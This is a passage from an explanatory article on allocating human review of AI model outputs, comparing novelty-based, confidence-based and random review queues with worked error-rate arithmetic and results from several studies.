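$$\text{familiar share of errors} = \frac{(1-u)\,e_f}{u\,e_u + (1-u)\,e_f} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{u}{1-u}\cdot\frac{e_u}{e_f}}.$$

In the example, $u/(1-u)$ is 1/9 and $e_u/e_f$ is 4, so familiar outputs contain 9/13, or 69%, of the errors. That share falls to one half when $e_u/e_f$ equals $(1-u)/u$. If 10% of outputs are unfamiliar, they must be nine times as error-prone as familiar ones to contain half the errors.

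| Unfamiliar share of outputs | Ratio of error rates needed for half the errors | Unfamiliar error rate needed if 5% of familiar outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | Impossible |
| 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 9 | 45% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 5% |

In most measurements, the error rate for rare subjects was at most 4 times the rate for popular ones. If unfamiliar outputs are wrong 4 times as often as familiar ones, familiar outputs still contain most of the errors when fewer than a fifth of outputs are unfamiliar.

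### Why checking unfamiliar outputs first can still be right

Spending the budget on unfamiliar outputs misses 69% of the errors, while random review would miss 90%. A review finds 0.2 errors on average if the output is unfamiliar and 0.05 if it is familiar. If the experts know nothing else about the outputs, they will find the most errors by checking every unfamiliar output before any familiar one. This is true whenever unfamiliar outputs have the higher error rate, even if the ratio is far below nine.

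The benefit to users is smaller than the number of errors found might suggest. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among outputs that nobody reviewed:

$$\text{error rate of unreviewed outputs} = \text{overall error rate} \times \frac{1 - \text{recall}}{1 - \text{share reviewed}}.$$

Reviewing the unfamiliar outputs finds 200 of the 650 errors, a recall of 31%. The other 69% of the errors are in the 90% of outputs that aren't reviewed, so the error rate there is 6.5% × 0.69/0.9, or 5%. With random review it would be 6.5%. Reviewing unfamiliar outputs therefore finds three times as many errors as random review, but lowers the error rate of the unreviewed outputs by only 1.5 percentage points.

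Reviewing unfamiliar outputs first also saves little work for a team that must find most of the errors. To find 70% of them, the experts must find 455. They would find 200 by reviewing all 1,000 unfamiliar outputs, but finding the other 255 would take about 5,100 reviews of familiar ones. The total would be about 6,100 reviews, compared with 7,000 if they chose outputs at random.

### A novelty queue tested on translations

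*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) is one of the few studies that measure what a novelty-based queue misses. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. Metzger gave a passage a high novelty score if it had many rare words and letter sequences, few stock phrases and no close neighbours among the other passages. Three other models, generally regarded as stronger, then judged a sample of 3,000 translations with the help of an existing human translation.

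From these judgements, Metzger estimated that 12.2% of all the translations contained an error. The error rate was 23.8% in the most novel fifth, which implies about 9.3% in the rest, so the most novel translations were about 2.6 times as likely to contain an error. An expert who checked only that fifth would find 39.0% of the errors, about twice as many as by checking the same number at random, and miss the other 61%. The expert would find nothing wrong in 76.2% of the translations checked.

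Novelty was a better guide to major errors, such as a reversed meaning or the omission of something essential. Checking the same fifth of outputs would find 48.7% of them. Major errors were about 3.8 times as common in that fifth as in the rest, and it would contain half of them if they were 4 times as common.

The absolute error rates are probably too high. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 mostly difficult cases by hand and accepted about a third of the translations that the models had marked as wrong. The score measures the novelty of the source passage, so the results may not apply to a review queue based on the novelty of the output.

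A related score was most useful at its highest values. It combined the novelty of the passage with the translation's distance from the source and from the other models' translations. Of the 500 translations with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, 49.6% contained an error. The rate was 16.8% in the rest of the top fifth and between 9.4% and 12.4% in each of the lower fifths. A reviewer with such a score might therefore check the highest-scoring translations and then choose the rest another way.

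Novelty is a poor way to choose what to review if a better score is available. Metzger also asked the three stronger models to rate each translation out of 100 without showing them the human translation. The average rating had an AUROC of 0.970 for major errors, and combining it with novelty at equal weight lowered that to 0.926. The 0.970 is inflated because the same three models had supplied the labels, but the ratings still reached 0.924 against Metzger's own labels. In the sample of 3,000, checking the most novel fifth found only two major errors that were not in the worst-rated fifth. The advantage of novelty is that it requires no further calls to a language model.

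### Queues based on doubt

Other recent studies compare checking random outputs with checking those a model has flagged as doubtful. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one model checked claims about heart disease against medical guidelines. A stronger model then reviewed 300 of the accepted claims and disputed 11. A clinician who did not know the models' verdicts judged all 11, along with 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

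Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims that were checked (2.2%). Disputed claims were therefore about 12 times as likely to be wrong, but there were so few of them that they would have to be 26 times as likely to be wrong to account for half the errors. If 2.2% of all the undisputed claims were wrong, they would contain about 6.5 errors, or 68% of the total. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the error rate among undisputed claims runs from 0.6% to 7.8%.

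A random check can also be too small to show whether a queue works. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed details that a language model had extracted from clinical trial plans. They confirmed 35 of the 40 details with the lowest model confidence and all 24 chosen at random. But even if 12% of the remaining details were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The error rate among the remaining details could therefore be almost as high as the 12.5% found in the low-confidence group.

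Choosing well which outputs to review can greatly reduce the number that need review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested a model that judged when patients had moved from one course of treatment to the next. To reduce the remaining error to 5%, clinicians had to review 112 of 136 patients when they chose them at random, 84 when they chose by the model's confidence, and 63 when they used the selection method in the title.

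### Severe errors and repeated errors

Finding the most errors is the wrong aim if some do much more damage than others. In the invented example, unfamiliar outputs are four times as likely to be wrong, so reviewing familiar ones prevents more harm if the average familiar error is more than four times as harmful. If it is five times as harmful, a thousand reviews would find 50 errors in familiar outputs or 200 in unfamiliar ones, but the 50 would do as much harm as 250 unfamiliar errors. Similarly, if an unfamiliar output takes more than four times as long to check as a familiar one, an hour spent on familiar outputs finds more errors.

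Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these considerations in one formula:

$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk of error} \times \text{ease of correction} \times \text{severity}}{\text{cost of review}}.$$

One test compared ranking outputs by risk alone with ranking them by review value, using 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and a budget of 144 reviews. The two methods found almost the same number of errors. But about 102 of the errors found by review value could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with 43 of those found by risk alone.

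Including ease of correction can keep severe errors out of the review queue. In one run that Park and colleagues analysed in detail, the review-value queue included almost every wrong number but none of the answers that exaggerated the scope of a finding. The researchers had rated exaggerations as twice as severe as wrong numbers, but harder to correct. The severity and ease ratings were assumptions, so the test shows how the formula changes a queue, not how much harm it would prevent in practice.

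A familiar error can also be worth finding because the model has repeated it many times. Suppose that 150 of the 450 familiar errors are the same mistake, such as the customer-service model's claim that people have 60 days to return a product. If the experts review 800 unfamiliar outputs and 200 familiar ones chosen at random, they have about a 97% chance of seeing the mistake. They can then search for the other copies and correct the model's instructions. On average, they would correct about 310 errors, compared with 200 if they spent all 1,000 reviews on unfamiliar outputs.

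This works only if someone can recognise the copies and fix their common cause. Experts who find a wrong name in one summary may learn nothing about the next. Unfamiliar errors can recur too, but if the reference set includes past outputs, the novelty score might flag the first "60 days" reply but not the hundredth.

### Random checks of familiar outputs

A team that checks only unfamiliar outputs never learns how often familiar ones are wrong. After 1,000 reviews, the experts in the example know that 200 unfamiliar outputs are wrong, but anywhere from 0 to 9,000 familiar outputs could be wrong too, so the overall error rate could be anything from 2% to 92%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives such bounds for any audit that leaves some outputs unchecked. Without an estimate of the familiar error rate, the team can't tell whether unfamiliar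 outputs are the better ones to check.

Moving 200 reviews from unfamiliar outputs to randomly chosen familiar ones would let the experts estimate the familiar error rate. If 10 of those 200 outputs are wrong, the experts would find 10 familiar errors but about 40 fewer unfamiliar ones, so they would find about 30 fewer errors overall. The 95% interval for the familiar error rate would be about 2.4% to 9%, or roughly 220 to 810 familiar errors in the batch. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that familiar outputs are wrong less often than unfamiliar ones.

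To estimate the overall error rate, the experts must weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Unfamiliar outputs make up 10% of the total and have a 20% error rate, while familiar outputs make up 90% and have a 5% error rate, so the estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%, or 6.5%. The experts will have found errors in about 17% of their reviews (170 of 1,000) because they checked most of the unfamiliar outputs and few of the familiar ones.

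If the only aim were to measure the overall error rate, most reviews should go to familiar outputs. The best allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each group a share of the reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors, $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. For the familiar outputs, this share is

$$\frac{0.9\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}{0.9\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.1\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.83.$$

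The table compares several ways to use the 1,000 reviews. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's sampling error.

| Unfamiliar outputs reviewed | Familiar outputs reviewed | Errors found | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | No estimate possible |
| 800 | 200 | 170 | 1.4 points |
| 500 | 500 | 125 | 0.9 points |
| 169 | 831 | 75 | 0.7 points |
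| About 100 (random) | About 900 | 65 | 0.7 points |

The best allocation for measurement finds fewer than half as many errors as the 800–200 split and is hardly more precise than random review. Choi and colleagues found a similarly small gain in precision when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.41 percentage points under Neyman's allocation and 2.46 when each group's share of the reviews matched its share of the answers. When every group got the same number of reviews, it was 4.56 points, because some groups contained very few answers.

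Neyman's allocation requires the error rates the audit is supposed to measure. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest checking about ten outputs from each group first and using the results to allocate the remaining reviews. But if the true error rate among familiar outputs is 5%, a sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no errors. If reviewers then estimated the error rate as zero, the formula would give the familiar group no further reviews. The researchers avoid this by adding half an error and half a correct answer to each group's results, so that no errors in ten counts as an error rate of 4.5%.

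Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of familiar outputs are wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs. They would report that 5.9% of familiar outputs are wrong, and about a third of the outputs they rejected would be correct. Choi and colleagues show how to adjust the estimate if the reviewers' own error rates are known. Measuring those rates requires a set of outputs that someone has checked more carefully.

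If outputs arrive continuously, a team can use random checks to decide how many others to review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reviews every output whose confidence is below a threshold and a small random share of the rest. If that share is 5%, each error found in the random checks represents about 20 errors among the outputs above the threshold, so the method raises the threshold sharply. When it finds an error below the threshold, it lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles near a level the team has chosen.

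The method would also work with a novelty score, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. A poor score only means more reviews. A larger random share makes the guarantee useful sooner. With a step size of 0.1 and a random share of 5%, the expected share of errors that escape is within 4.6 percentage points of the target after 650 errors. With a random share of 1%, it is only guaranteed to be within 17 points. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and image labelling, the method generally stayed close to its target. Gibbs and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right.

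### Looking for unknown unknowns

A small random sample can estimate how common familiar errors are, but it may miss rare ones that do great damage. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a program that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the program misses 5% of such pages, people would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

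Attenberg and colleagues call an error an "unknown unknown" if the model makes it with high confidence. Checking the outputs a model is least sure about mostly finds known unknowns, which there was already reason to doubt. An unknown unknown can be a familiar output or an unfamiliar one.

The researchers paid people to search the web for pages that the program would misclassify, and paid more for errors it made more confidently. For hate speech, 27% of the pages they submitted were errors, compared with 9% in a random sample spread evenly over the program's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the submitted errors, the program had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless.

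The comparison favours the human searchers, because they could see how the program classified a page before deciding whether to submit it, and the 27% doesn't count the pages they tried and dropped. Still, they found errors that the usual checks would rarely reach, and many of these had enough in common for a new model to learn from them. This suggests the errors came from whole areas that the program handled badly, rather than from isolated cases. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more guidance by showing them simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions and asking them to find exceptions.

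In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues tried to find such errors automatically. In one test, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. It could separate these by colour alone, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The researchers sorted its confident predictions into groups of similar pictures, checked a few from each group, and then concentrated on the groups where they had found errors.

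They compared this with a novelty queue, which checks the pictures farthest from the training data first. The novelty queue did worse with the same number of reviews, even though it used the training pictures and the other method did not. The test should have suited the novelty queue, because the errors came from kinds of dog that were missing from the training data. One likely reason it did worse is that distance from the training data stays the same whatever the reviewers find. If the most distant pictures turn out to be unusual but correctly labelled cats, the novelty queue continues to the next most distant picture, while the other method moves to a different group.

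### Checking a new kind of output before its error rate is known

The method used by Lakkaraju and colleagues also contains an argument for reviewing novelty. It chooses the next group to check by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the average benefit of past reviews. If we count each error found as a benefit of 1 and ignore the cost of reviews and an adjustment for groups that shrink as people check them, the priority of a group is

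$$\text{priority} = \text{share wrong so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of reviews in that group and $t$ is the number in all groups. Suppose reviewers have found 4 errors in 20 reviews of one group and none in 2 reviews of another. The priorities are 0.76 and 1.76, so the next review goes to the group with no known errors. Two reviews say very little about that group, and it might contain many errors.

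A new kind of output can therefore deserve a few reviews even if it is probably fine. Suppose a company starts offering its chatbot in another country, which adds 500 replies about that country's law to the outputs in the example. The team thinks there is a 90% chance that 2% of these replies are wrong and a 10% chance that 60% are. Their expected error rate is 7.8%, well below the 20% for the other 1,000 unfamiliar outputs. If the team reviewed outputs in order of expected error rate, it would use up the budget on those 1,000 before reaching the new replies.

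Reviewing ten replies would almost certainly show whether the group is mostly fine or mostly wrong, because a group with a 60% error rate has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing ten correct replies in a row. If the replies are mostly fine, the team misses about two errors that it would have found by using those ten reviews elsewhere. If 60% are wrong, reviewing all 500 finds 300 errors, while reviewing 500 other unfamiliar outputs would find 100. On average, checking ten replies first finds about 18 more errors.

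*PairAudit* (2026) tested ways to choose records for human review when the data include subtypes the model has not seen before, and it reports cases in which errors from these subtypes made a large difference. On one dataset, its queue led to 1,887 corrections, compared with 1,098 for the original queue with the same budget. It corrected about 831 more errors from unseen subtypes and about 41 fewer of other kinds. The method first uses some of its reviews to test whether a proposed change to the queue helps. Making the same change without this test led to fewer corrections.

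The team may also not know how serious errors in a new kind of output would be. Past reviews may show that errors in ordinary replies are mostly wrong dates, but they can't show how much harm a mistake about another country's law would do. Ten reviews are enough to detect a high error rate, but not a rare error that could do serious damage. If 1% of the 500 replies contained such an error, ten reviews would find none of them about nine times out of ten. If even one such error would be intolerable, the team may have to check all 500 replies or delay the launch, even if nearly all of them are right.

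This reason for checking novelty applies to outputs unlike those people have already reviewed. The reference set should therefore contain only reviewed outputs, because if it contains every past output, an output can become familiar without anyone having checked it. With only reviewed outputs in the set, the "60 days" reply would stay unfamiliar, however often the model repeated it, until someone reviewed a reply like it.
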